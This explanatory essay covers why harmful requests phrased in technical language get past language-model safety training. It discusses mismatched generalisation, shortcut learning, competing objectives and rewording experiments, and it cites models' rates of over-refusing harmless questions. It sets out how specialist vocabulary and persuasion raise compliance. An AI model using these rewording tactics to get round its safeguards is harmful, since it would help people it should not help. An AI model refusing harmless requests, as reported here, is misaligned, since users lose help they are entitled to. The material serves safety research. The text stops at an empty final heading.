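# Why harmful intent in technical language gets past safety training

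## How models learn to refuse, and what technical language changes

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which developers train to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as making weapons or breaking into computer systems. According to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an account of safety training at OpenAI, this training works against openly malicious requests but can fail when a malicious request looks ordinary. The technical language of chemistry, engineering, medicine or programming can make a malicious request look ordinary. A model's refusal might depend on how a request sounds or on what a full answer would let someone do. The two usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one matters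 to the refusal.

### Pretraining and refusal training

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Most companies do not publish what that text contains, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of its model's 5.93 trillion tokens: 76% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents and 6.9% from computer code. The team also gave more weight to web pages about science, technology and software, because smaller models trained on that mixture did better on tests. Predicting the next line of a chemistry paper requires some knowledge of chemistry, so a model gains a good deal of specialist knowledge, and much practice in the prose that specialists write, before it learns to decline requests.

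Refusal training belongs to post-training, and it usually begins with demonstrations. Developers collect prompts, attach to each the answer they want, and train the model to reproduce it. Harmful prompts go into the same collection with a refusal as the answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the standard objective, which for a single example comes to this:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p_{\theta}(y \mid x)$$

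Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the wanted answer, and *p* is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, gives to that answer. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Training averages the loss over ordinary prompts paired with ordinary answers and harmful prompts paired with refusals, and lowers it by making the wanted answers more probable. The formula doesn't include the reason a refusal was right, so the model can learn to refuse based on any feature of the prompt that predicts refusal, whether that is the damage an answer could cause or just an unpleasant word.

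The next stage of training uses rewards. In the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *RISA* (2026) summarises, people rank several answers to a prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Yuan and colleagues explain that for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, the reward on safety prompts depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

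Post-training is small compared with the training before it, and safety is a small part of post-training. Ettinger and colleagues report that developing the base model took over 90% of the computing power for Olmo 3. Of the 2.27 million demonstration prompts for the smaller reasoning version, about 90,000 (4%) concern safety, and they come from three datasets the team had already used for an earlier model. A further step trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and about 11,900 of its 200,000 prompts concern safety. For every topic, the team took the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model. The final step, reinforcement learning, has about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, but no safety category. The model's score on safety tests still rose from 67.7 to 70.7 during that step, so prompt counts are only a rough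 guide to what a model learns.

Developers have practical reasons to keep refusal training small. They can gather pretraining text by crawling the web, but a person or another model has to produce each refusal demonstration. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work in which a collection with roughly 5% refusals was often enough to bring safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. *RISA* reports that the same work found that excessive safety training makes models refuse safe prompts. Refusal training also covers a narrower range of text than pretraining. It consists mostly of messages to an assistant, drawn from a handful of collections, while pretraining includes journal articles, manuals and source code. Under the explanation that researchers call mismatched generalisation, a model's abilities therefore extend to kinds of input that its refusal training did not cover.

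Researchers disagree about how deeply the second stage changes a model. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, models learn their knowledge in pretraining and post-training only brings it to the surface. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes this measurable using the length of the shortest program that, with access to a model, reaches a given score on a task. Programs of about 151 kilobytes, the size of one photograph, were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Critics point to tasks on which models keep improving with much more post-training. The paper's experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, not refusal. A natural guess, though, is that refusal training may also leave hazardous knowledge in place and teach the model to withhold it, which may take little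 training.

### Register, intent, consequence and dual use

A register is a variety of language used for a particular purpose or setting, such as laboratory prose, engineering specifications or code. Registers have no sharp boundaries, and one request can mix several. Harmful intent is a person's aim of using the answer to do harm, which a model can infer only from the text and whatever else it has about the user. The consequence of an answer is what it would let someone do, however the request is worded, and working instructions are as usable by an attacker as by a curious student.

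Much specialist knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of diagnosing a security weakness and handling a hazardous material. Yuan and colleagues classify requests from the prompt alone: a malicious request states or strongly implies a harmful aim, a benign one is clearly harmless, and a dual-use one leaves the aim unclear. Technical wording tends to move a request from the malicious class to the dual-use class, because a specification seldom includes its purpose. The consequences of answering may be the same. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model o3 fully answered one request but refused another that asked for the same technical information in different words. A single hand-picked pair does not show how often this happens.

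Studies of disguised requests often run technical register together with other things that deserve separate treatment:

- **Specialist vocabulary** changes the terms and the tone. The request stays readable and whole, and it contains no story about who is asking.
- **A claimed profession or purpose** adds a statement about the asker. The statement may be true, and it may properly change the answer.
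- **Encoding** puts the request into another notation, such as Morse code, which the model has to decode before it can respond.
- **Splitting** divides a task into parts that do little harm one at a time, so that a check on each request misses the sum.

Vocabulary and claimed profession are the hardest to separate, because a reader may infer from the style alone that the writer is an expert. If a study adds a professional persona and specialist terms together, its results cannot show which one made the difference.

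Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested different kinds of rewording separately in *SORRY-Bench*. They wrote 440 unsafe instructions and reworded each in 20 ways, including with technical terms, role play, persuasion and encoding. Technical terms raised compliance in all eight models they tested this way. Encoding lowered it in most of them, but mainly because the models could not understand the encoded text and produced gibberish, which the scoring counts as refusal. Averaging the results for technical terms and encoding would have hidden these opposite effects.

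### The grid of wording and consequence

In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) give each request a label *s* for the risk that its wording suggests and a label *o* for the risk of its outcome. Each label is either 0 or 1, which gives a grid of four cells. The researchers also built a benchmark on this idea.

| | Harmful consequence (*o* = 1) | Harmless consequence (*o* = 0) |
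|---|---|---|
| **Alarming wording (*s* = 1)** | Plainly harmful: the model should refuse | Alarming but harmless: the model should answer, and a refusal is an over-refusal |
| **Neutral wording (*s* = 0)** | Harmless-sounding but harmful: the model should refuse, and an answer is harmful compliance | Plainly harmless: the model should answer |

Wu and colleagues give the question of how to kill a Python process as an example of one that models often refuse. Python is a programming language, and killing a process means stopping a running program. The question belongs in the alarming-but-harmless cell because it contains a violent verb but the answer hurts nobody. Replacing "kill" with "stop" moves it to the plainly harmless cell, although the answer is the same. A request for some hazardous procedure X, written in the neutral prose of a laboratory protocol, belongs in the opposite corner.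 It has no trigger words, but a full answer would be just as dangerous as if the request had included a target.

A model can make either error in more than one cell. For instance, it may answer a plainly harmful request. But only the mismatched requests, where *s* and *o* differ, show what its refusals depend on, because a model that reacted only to wording would get a perfect score on the matched ones.

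Early evidence suggested that wording causes over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as how to "kill a Python process", and 200 unsafe contrasts, such as how to "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, nearly all of them questions about the private data of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to certain words and phrases. Those models are long out of date, but *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) links the same error to the training data. The harmless queries that models wrongly refused were closer to phrases from the harmful training examples than the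 queries they accepted were.

Ordinary test sets are poorly suited to measuring how a model responds to intent. Uppaal and colleagues point out that the malicious prompts in these sets may be more specific or more technical than the benign ones, so a difference in the model's behaviour could come from topic, difficulty or wording instead of intent. They therefore hold the task fixed and vary only the intent.

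The grid is a simplification, because risk comes in degrees on both axes and the consequence of answering depends on how much the answer reveals. A dual-use question may have a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one, so neither "refuse" nor "answer" fully fits its cell.

### Scoring a refusal

Most findings about refusal are compliance rates, meaning the share of harmful requests that a model answers in substance. Xie and colleagues count a response as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. They count a response that begins with "Sure" but offers nothing useful as a refusal.

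Experiments produce too many responses for people to read, so researchers usually have another language model, called the judge, evaluate them. Xie and colleagues collected 7,040 human labels to test which judges were reliable. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and reaches 100% when two raters always agree. A keyword search scored 37% against the human labels, GPT-4o scored 79%, and a small model they trained on part of the labels scored 81%.

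Automatic judges do worse on responses to deliberate attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a team from the Technical University of Munich and the Montreal institute Mila compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The team collected labels only for responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result applies to doubtful cases and should not be extended to the many plain refusals.

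Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found a similar pattern when they ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 responses. The evaluators all agreed on 928 responses, but because they disagreed on the other 112, the attack's reported success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two evaluators also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, and one flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. A second, much stronger attack had a higher success rate under every evaluator, but the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. The direction of a large effect is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

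Even a correct verdict of "compliance" does not establish harm. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether a model fulfilled the request from whether its output could cause damage, and they found that evaluators weigh the two differently. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* measure willingness, so they count malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. Establishing actual harm would require knowing whether the instructions work, whether the person could carry them out, and whether a web search would have provided the same help.

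This gap is widest for technical answers, because checking them takes expertise. Wan and colleagues noticed while labelling that a person with programming experience can tell whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Judge models may also be misled by wording. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites studies in which judges relied more on malicious-sounding language than on real harmful knowledge. Such a judge would miss a dangerous answer written in neutral scientific language and flag a useless one that sounds malicious, so it could repeat the mistake that researchers want it to detect.

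## Theoretical explanations

A single example can fit several explanations. Yuan and colleagues printed extracts from o3's reasoning on OpenAI's pair of requests, in which the model answered one wording and refused the other. o3 treated the request as a technical calculation in the wording it answered, but cited a policy on weapons and concluded that the policy applied in the wording it refused. The model had therefore learned a relevant policy but cited it for only one wording.

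Harmful intent in technical language may get past safety training for at least four reasons. Refusal training may not have covered requests written in that style (mismatched generalisation). Training to be helpful may have outweighed training to refuse (competing objectives). The model may have learned to refuse only when it meets certain phrases (shortcut learning). Or the request may have been ambiguous, and the model may have reasonably guessed that a user who writes like an engineer is an engineer. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model, but they predict different errors and require different remedies.

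### Mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed mismatched generalisation and competing objectives as explanations for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Mismatched generalisation occurs when refusal training covers a narrower range of requests than the model can follow. The model then answers harmful requests that the training didn't cover, because it has never learned to decline anything like them.

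Harmful intent in technical language gets past safety training only if the model understands the request and its refusal training did not cover that kind of request. A more capable model can therefore be less safe, because it understands more requests. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests in one encoding, while the stronger GPT-4 could follow them but applied fewer safeguards. In *SORRY-Bench*, most models produced gibberish when given encoded text, which is consistent with the need for the model to understand the request.

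For this reason, Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models and more data alone will solve the problem. Each new ability adds another kind of input for refusal training to cover. They argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter built on a weaker model can't flag a message that the weaker model can't decode. By the same reasoning, a filter with limited ability in chemistry may not recognise what a chemical specification describes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that safety measures developers add after initial training may not work for all inputs, and that people can sometimes get around them by writing in a language that is rare in the training data.

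The idea that refusals carry over to new kinds of text less well than abilities do explains failures on coded messages better than failures on technical language. A coded message looks unlike anything in refusal training, but laboratory prose is ordinary English with a specialised vocabulary, so a model's refusals could plausibly carry over to it. The explanation works for technical language only if refusals carry over less well than abilities even between fairly similar kinds of text.

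Experiments on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, give some evidence that safe behaviour is hard to generalize to new tasks. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared learning from a safe teacher with learning from one that did the tasks while ignoring safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new ones. The paper's explanation is that the safe way to do a task depends on the task in a complicated way, so more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough. Something similar could apply to refusals, since the details that make an answer dangerous differ between chemistry and network security. But the experiments tested actions, so the result may not carry over to the wording of requests.

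If mismatched generalisation is the main problem, new training examples should help with the styles they cover but do little for others. Wei and colleagues saw this pattern in an early version of Claude, which appeared to have been trained against harmful role play. It refused every role-play attack they tried but remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack. It also refused a harmless control request placed in the same role-play setting. Mismatched generalisation concerns refusals that don't extend far enough, so it doesn't predict the refusal of a harmless request.

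The paper acknowledges an important limitation. Its explanations could be confirmed only indirectly, because the training data and internal workings of GPT-4 and Claude were not available to inspect. Researchers can check whether refusal datasets actually lack technical prose by reading the datasets.

### Competing objectives

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, to follow instructions and to avoid harm. Wei and colleagues argue that these aims can conflict on a particular prompt, and that nothing in the training guarantees that safety wins. They point to the objective OpenAI used for InstructGPT, which in simplified form is:

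$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

Training aims to maximize this quantity. The first term is the average reward for giving answer *y* to prompt *x*. The second is a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, and the third is a bonus for continuing to predict pretraining text *z* well. The constants β and γ set how much the last two terms count. A refusal can earn a high reward and still be penalized under the second term if the earlier version of the model would have answered. The reward also has to cover helpfulness on ordinary requests, so the first term involves a trade-off too.

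A harmful request written as a precise technical specification closely resembles the ordinary work requests that training rewards a model for answering in full, so the model may have a strong tendency to complete it. The same request in hostile language resembles few such requests. On this view, the model may recognise the harm equally well in both versions but have a stronger tendency to help with the technical one.

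A larger model trained on the same objective would have the same conflict, so Wei and colleagues suggest that a full solution might have to bring human values into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) notes that existing safety training often makes models less helpful on harmless prompts as it makes them safer on malicious ones, which is the clearest sign that safety and helpfulness conflict. But training can do more than trade harmful answers for wrong refusals. The paper also reports that SEAR-1.5B, a small model deliberately trained with opposing rewards, achieved a better combination of safety and helpfulness than other open models of its type and size. A model that does better on both counts has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. So at least some of the errors in ordinary safety training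 come from failing to make this distinction, and would remain however developers balanced safety and helpfulness.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' gains from safety training lasted through later training for helpfulness. Earlier studies mostly found that helpfulness training erodes safety, and that even further training on harmless data can weaken refusals. All 19 openly available models in the 2026 study had scored poorly on safety before its added safety training. The paper suggests that developers' own safety training may not carry over to complex tasks with tools, which is closer to mismatched generalisation than to competing objectives.

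Competing objectives is the hardest of the four explanations to test from behaviour alone, because researchers can attribute almost any harmful answer to helpfulness outweighing safety, and any wrong refusal to the reverse. To test it, they need evidence from inside the model that it detected the harm and still helped.

### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their locations. At least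 three rules fitted the training pictures, based on the object's shape, its position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the training data favoured shape, the rule people had in mind.

Real systems make similar mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that failed to recognise cows away from grass, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Collecting more data seldom removes the problem, because the larger dataset usually contains the same coincidences. The standard type of training loss, which is also used for refusal demonstrations, adds to the problem. Once a simple feature predicts the right answer, the loss is close to zero, so there is little pressure to learn anything more difficult.

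In refusal training, a model may learn to use hostile wording as a shortcut for recognizing harm. If most of the harmful examples sound hostile and most of the harmless ones don't, a rule based only on wording will do nearly as well in training as one based on consequences. Such a rule would answer a harmful request written in neutral technical prose and refuse a harmless question about killing a Python process. Shortcut learning therefore explains both kinds of error.

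In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked a reasoning model through reinforcement learning on safety prompts to look for shortcuts as they formed. In the first 40 steps, reward and over-refusal both rose quickly. The model also became more dependent on its chat template, the fixed formatting that surrounds a user's message, so removing the template made it less safe. Between steps 40 and 100, this dependence shrank but over-refusal kept rising. After step 100, the reward was close to its maximum and the training signal became very weak. Liu and colleagues infer that the model first linked refusal to formatting and then to sensitive words, and that the training signal faded before the model had learned to judge intent. The curves are consistent with this, but they don't show directly what the model was responding to at each stage.

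Liu and colleagues want the model to learn to recognize the intent of a request rather than its consequences. A model could pass their tests by becoming good at spotting malicious aims and still answer a dangerous request that gave no sign of any aim.

Harmless words can trigger refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples and found that the remaining wording could still trigger refusals of harmless queries. The style of the training answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated the refusals in safety data into a statement of refusal and an explanation, and found that stock openings made models more sensitive to superficial cues. This is plausible if models easily learn to associate a short, fixed phrase with an equally simple feature of the prompt. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) estimates how much each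 word contributes to refusal.

### A toy model of a wording shortcut

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how a learner can end up relying on wording even though consequence predicts the right answer perfectly. Suppose a model sees two signals in each request. The consequence signal *c* is +1 if the answer would be harmful and −1 if it would be harmless. The wording signal *w* is +2 if the request sounds alarming and −2 if it sounds neutral. Wording has the larger signal because hostile words are easy to pick up, while working out a consequence takes knowledge and inference. The model adds the signals with weights *a* and *b*, and refuses when the total is positive:

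$$\text{score} = a\,c + b\,w$$

In training, every harmful request sounds alarming and every harmless one sounds neutral, so the two signals always agree. Suppose also that the model must get each training example right by a margin of at least 1, which requires *a* + 2*b* to be at least 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, including (1, 0), which uses consequence alone, and (0, 0.5), which uses wording alone. The pair (0.2, 0.4) has the smallest *a*² + *b*², at 0.2, compared with 1 for consequence alone.

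Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that ordinary training tends towards the smallest-weight solution by itself, so choosing that solution is less arbitrary than it may look. The standard training method, gradient descent, adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss. For a linear model of this type, when some rule can separate the two classes perfectly, gradient descent gradually settles on the same direction as the smallest-weight rule with a fixed margin.

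When the weights are (0.2, 0.4), wording contributes 0.8 of a plainly harmful request's total score of 1. The model gets every matched request right and both kinds of mismatched request wrong.

| Request | *c* | *w* | Score with weights (0.2, 0.4) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | +1 | +2 | +1: refuses | +1: refuses |
| Harmless-sounding but harmful | +1 | −2 | −0.6: answers | +1: refuses |
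| Alarming but harmless | −1 | +2 | +0.6: refuses | −1: answers |
| Plainly harmless | −1 | −2 | −1: answers | −1: answers |

Adding a single harmful request in neutral wording to the training set means the weights must also satisfy *a* − 2*b* ≥ 1. The smallest pair that meets both conditions is (1, 0). With these weights the model ignores wording, so it also gets the alarming but harmless requests right, although the training set contains none.

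The model follows whichever signal is stronger. If the wording signal has size *k* and the consequence signal has size 1, the original training set gives a harmful request in neutral wording a score of (1 − *k*²)/(1 + *k*²), which is negative whenever *k* is greater than 1. Making consequences easier for the model to detect would therefore help even with no new examples.

The cure is much too easy in this toy case because there are only two signals, so the model has no other way to fit the extra example. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a linear model with 300 signals. One always indicated the right answer, one was a shortcut that was ten times as large and right 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. They trained the model on 1,000 examples, of which about 100 would have contradicted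 the shortcut. It was 100% accurate in training, but less than 40% accurate on test data where the shortcut was usually wrong, which is worse than guessing.

The model had used the noise to fit the examples that contradicted the shortcut. In effect, it memorised them as exceptions and kept using the shortcut for everything else. Puli and colleagues proved that this can happen even when there are more examples than signals. A language model has far more than 300 signals, so it might learn to refuse the specific technical requests in its training set without learning why they were harmful. More varied examples should make this memorisation harder. Puli and colleagues also changed the loss to favour equal margins on all examples. In their linear setting, a rule with equal margins relies only on the perfect signal.

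What happens inside a model that uses a shortcut affects how hard the problem is to repair. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that classifiers that seemed to rely heavily on a shortcut had often still learned the intended features. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the answer, matched or beat the best existing methods on standard tests. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) similarly found that the benefits of group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the subgroup with the worst results, came largely from giving better weights to features the network had already learned. But according to *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks keep shortcut features even after they have learned the intended ones well.

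These findings suggest that a model may base its refusals on a request's wording even when it contains usable information about the consequence of answering. The findings come from classifiers, which have a much simpler job than chatbots, so researchers still have to test this prediction on language models.

### Real ambiguity

The text of a technical request sometimes doesn't contain enough information for anyone to judge whether it is harmful, so a harmful answer is not always the failure of training that the earlier explanations describe. Engineers, doctors and chemists routinely write in technical language, and most of them have legitimate reasons for their questions. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that the harm of many requests depends on who is asking and why. A system that has only the text must then refuse some legitimate users or help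 some malicious ones, however good its training is.

On this view, register is evidence about the person asking. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, similarly treats what users say about themselves as evidence. Claude usually can't verify a claim about someone's job or purpose, but the claim can still make a harmless reading more or less likely. The document recommends imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them, which makes Claude's decisions more like policies than individual choices.

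How a policy should use this evidence depends on what the mistakes cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that the person asking is malicious. Count the cost of wrongly refusing a legitimate person as 1, and the cost of helping a malicious one as *R*. Answering has an expected cost of *pR*, and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the model should refuse when:

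$$pR > 1-p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{R+1}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 technically worded requests is malicious, compared with 1 in 5 openly hostile ones, and that helping a malicious user does 100 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The model should then refuse when the probability of malice exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. If a wrong refusal counts as one unit of harm, answering 1,000 technically worded requests does 100 units of harm and refusing them does 999, so the model should answer. Answering 1,000 hostile requests does 20,000 units and refusing them does 800, so it should refuse. The model would be right to treat the two groups differently even if everyone asked for the same information.

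If helping a malicious user does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the threshold for refusal falls to 1/10,001. Counting each wrong refusal as one unit of harm, answering the 1,000 technically worded requests now does 10,000 units of harm, while refusing them does 999. The model should therefore refuse both groups, even though technical wording is as good a sign of innocence as before.

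With these figures, register should change the decision only when *R* is between 4 and 999. If the harm is smaller, the model should answer both groups, and if it is larger, it should refuse both. So even if register is fair evidence about who is asking, it should not decide the most severe cases. Anthropic's document contains the same reasoning in words. Some tasks are so dangerous that Anthropic wants Claude to decline even if only one user in 1,000, or in a million, could use them to harm others. Others are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the tasks could do little damage or the benefit to everyone else is high. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse help that could lead to large loss of life even when the user is probably doing something legitimate, such as vaccine research. These statements describe Anthropic's aims and don't establish how Claude behaves.

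Technical wording is also fragile evidence of good intent. If answering a malicious request does 100 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one, answering technically worded requests is right only while fewer than about 10 in 1,000 are malicious. If malicious users learn that technical wording gets answers, more of them will adopt it and the malicious proportion will rise. Wybitul argues more generally that adversaries can easily fabricate any context a system infers from their text. The proposed solution is to verify users, with identity checks for moderately risky material and professional certificates for the most dangerous. These would be harder to fake than a writing style, but they would link people's identities to their questions and could exclude researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates.

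A user's stated intent can also justify refusing a request that would otherwise be acceptable. Anthropic's document says that Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who adds that the knife is for killing a relative. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar rule at OpenAI, under which a model should refuse someone who clearly intends harm even if the information is otherwise permissible. So developers want some refusals to depend on what users say about their aims, and a refusal that changes with wording isn't necessarily a mistake. It is a mistake when the wording reveals nothing about the user's aim, as with "kill" in a question about Python, or when the harm would be so severe that the model should refuse even a user who is probably innocent.

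Ambiguity can't explain everything, however. The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* considers only requests that everyone involved in training would have wanted the model to refuse. Models refuse these requests in a familiar form but sometimes comply when the form is unusual. The post concludes that the models learned a rule that produces refusals under training conditions but isn't the rule their developers intended. That seems right for severe harms, where the expected harm justifies refusal at almost any probability of malice. It's much less convincing for the many dual-use questions in the middle ground, which may have no correct answer.

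The argument that compares refusing with answering fully also leaves out a third option, a safe partial answer. Training that focuses on consequences, such as OpenAI's safe-completions, is meant to make models better at giving such answers.

### What each explanation predicts

One of the better ways to tell shortcut learning from a sensible response to ambiguity is to compare harms of different severity. If a model relies on a wording shortcut, neutral prose should get harmful requests past it about as often when the harm is catastrophic as when it is minor. If the model weighs evidence about the user, neutral prose should have less effect as the harm becomes more severe.

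Mismatched generalisation and shortcut learning are harder to separate, since a shortcut is one reason why refusals might fail to carry over to new styles. If a hostile word is added to an otherwise technical request, a model that relies on trigger words should start refusing again, but a model that never learned to refuse in that style should change much less. Competing objectives predicts that the model represents the harm internally with or without the hostile word, which would mainly be tested by examining its internal activity.

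The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own. A real model's behavior may match a mixture of these predictions, and the mixture may differ between chemistry and code.

| Explanation | Mismatched requests | Added training data | Internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mismatched generalisation** | The model answers harmful requests in styles that refusal training missed. There is no particular reason for it to refuse alarming but harmless ones. | New examples help in the styles they cover and do little elsewhere. | The link between harm and refusal weakens as the style moves further from the training examples. |
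| **Competing objectives** | The model answers harmful requests that resemble ordinary work. It refuses more harmless ones if training puts more weight on safety. | More refusal examples reduce harmful answers but increase wrong refusals. | The model registers the harm, and a stronger tendency to help outweighs it. |
| **Shortcut learning** | The model makes both errors, and the severity of the harm makes little difference. | More of the same data does little. Mismatched examples help, unless the model memorises them as exceptions. | Refusal follows wording, although information about the consequence may also be present. |
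| **Real ambiguity** | The model answers neutral requests when the possible harm is moderate and refuses them when it is severe. | More text does little to reveal who is asking. Training can set better thresholds, and verified information about users helps more. | Register changes an estimate of the user's intent, which the model combines with a separate estimate of severity. |

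## Experiments that change the wording of a request

The most direct way to test whether refusal depends on wording is to express one harmful request in several ways and count how often models refuse each version. Keeping the request the same is hard, because technical terms can make it vaguer or turn a demand for instructions into a question about a topic. A model that answers may then be responding to a different request. Some experiments try to change only the style, while others add a sentence about the person asking or change what the answer would contain.

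### Technical terms and other rewordings

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie and colleagues took unsafe commands, ten on each of 44 topics, and reworded them in six writing styles, with five persuasion techniques, in four codes and in five other languages. Using technical terms raised compliance by 8 to 19 percentage points across eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o had the largest rise, from 30% to 49%. Compliance nearly doubled in GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 16% to 31%, and in Google's Gemma 7B, from 18% to 35%.

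The table shows how the writing styles and persuasion changed compliance, in percentage points. The persuasion row first averages the five techniques for each model.

| Rewording | Models with higher compliance | Average change | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion** | 8 of 8 | +38 | +14 to +60 |
| **Technical terms** | 8 of 8 | +14 | +8 to +19 |
| **Role play** | 6 of 8 | +11 | −4 to +30 |
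| **Uncommon dialects** | 5 of 8 | +5 | −4 to +14 |
| **Misspellings** | 6 of 8 | +3 | −2 to +12 |
| **Slang** | 4 of 8 | +1 | −11 to +12 |
| **Questions** | 2 of 8 | −4 | −13 to +2 |

Technical terms were the only writing style that raised compliance in every model. This counts against the simplest version of mismatched generalisation. If models complied merely because a request looked unfamiliar, slang, dialects and misspellings should have worked about as well. Technical terms tend to replace trigger words with neutral ones, which could raise compliance if a model had learned a wording shortcut. They also make a request look like ordinary professional work, which could raise compliance if helpfulness competes with safety. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a single rewording makes both changes.

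Persuasion raised compliance much more than technical terms did. Across five persuasion techniques and eight models, the persuasive version had the larger effect in 37 of 40 same-model comparisons. The persuasive versions changed the wording and also gave the model unverified reasons to help, such as arguments, evidence or the backing of an authority.

The smaller differences in the table may be noise. With one answer to each of 440 requests, chance could easily move a compliance rate by about six points. OpenChat 3.5's rate rose 8 points from 68% with technical terms, only just more than that. Compliance rose in all eight models, which is more convincing than any single result, but the models all received the same rewritten requests, so a flaw in the rewriting would affect all of them.

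The result is also less informative about specialist hazards because the 44 topics include insults, fake news, religious promotion and legal advice as well as malware and illegal weapons. A rise of 14 points across the whole set shows that technical vocabulary can weaken refusals in general, but the effect for chemistry or computer security could be larger or smaller.

### Whether the rewriting kept the harm constant

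Xie and colleagues showed GPT-4 a few examples, then had it write the versions in different styles and with persuasion. In describing this procedure, they don't mention checking that each new version asked for something equally harmful. If GPT-4 softened some requests, models might have answered more often simply because the requests were less harmful.

The scoring gives some protection against rewordings that soften a request, because the human raters and the automatic judge compared each answer with the original command, not the reworded one. Suppose a command to write instructions for assembling a bookshelf becomes a technical question about the strength of modular shelving. An essay on shelf strength would answer the new question but wouldn't help anyone assemble the bookshelf, so it should count as a refusal. Softened requests should therefore tend to lower the measured compliance rate.

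That protection depends on the judge detecting the difference. Xie and colleagues found answers to reworded requests harder to score. Some answers to persuasive versions contained a list that looked like compliance but did not fulfil the original request. Answers to technical versions probably pose a similar problem. The rise with technical terms is probably real, because it appeared in every model and the scoring guarded against one obvious source of error. Its exact size is uncertain.

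### Results on newer models

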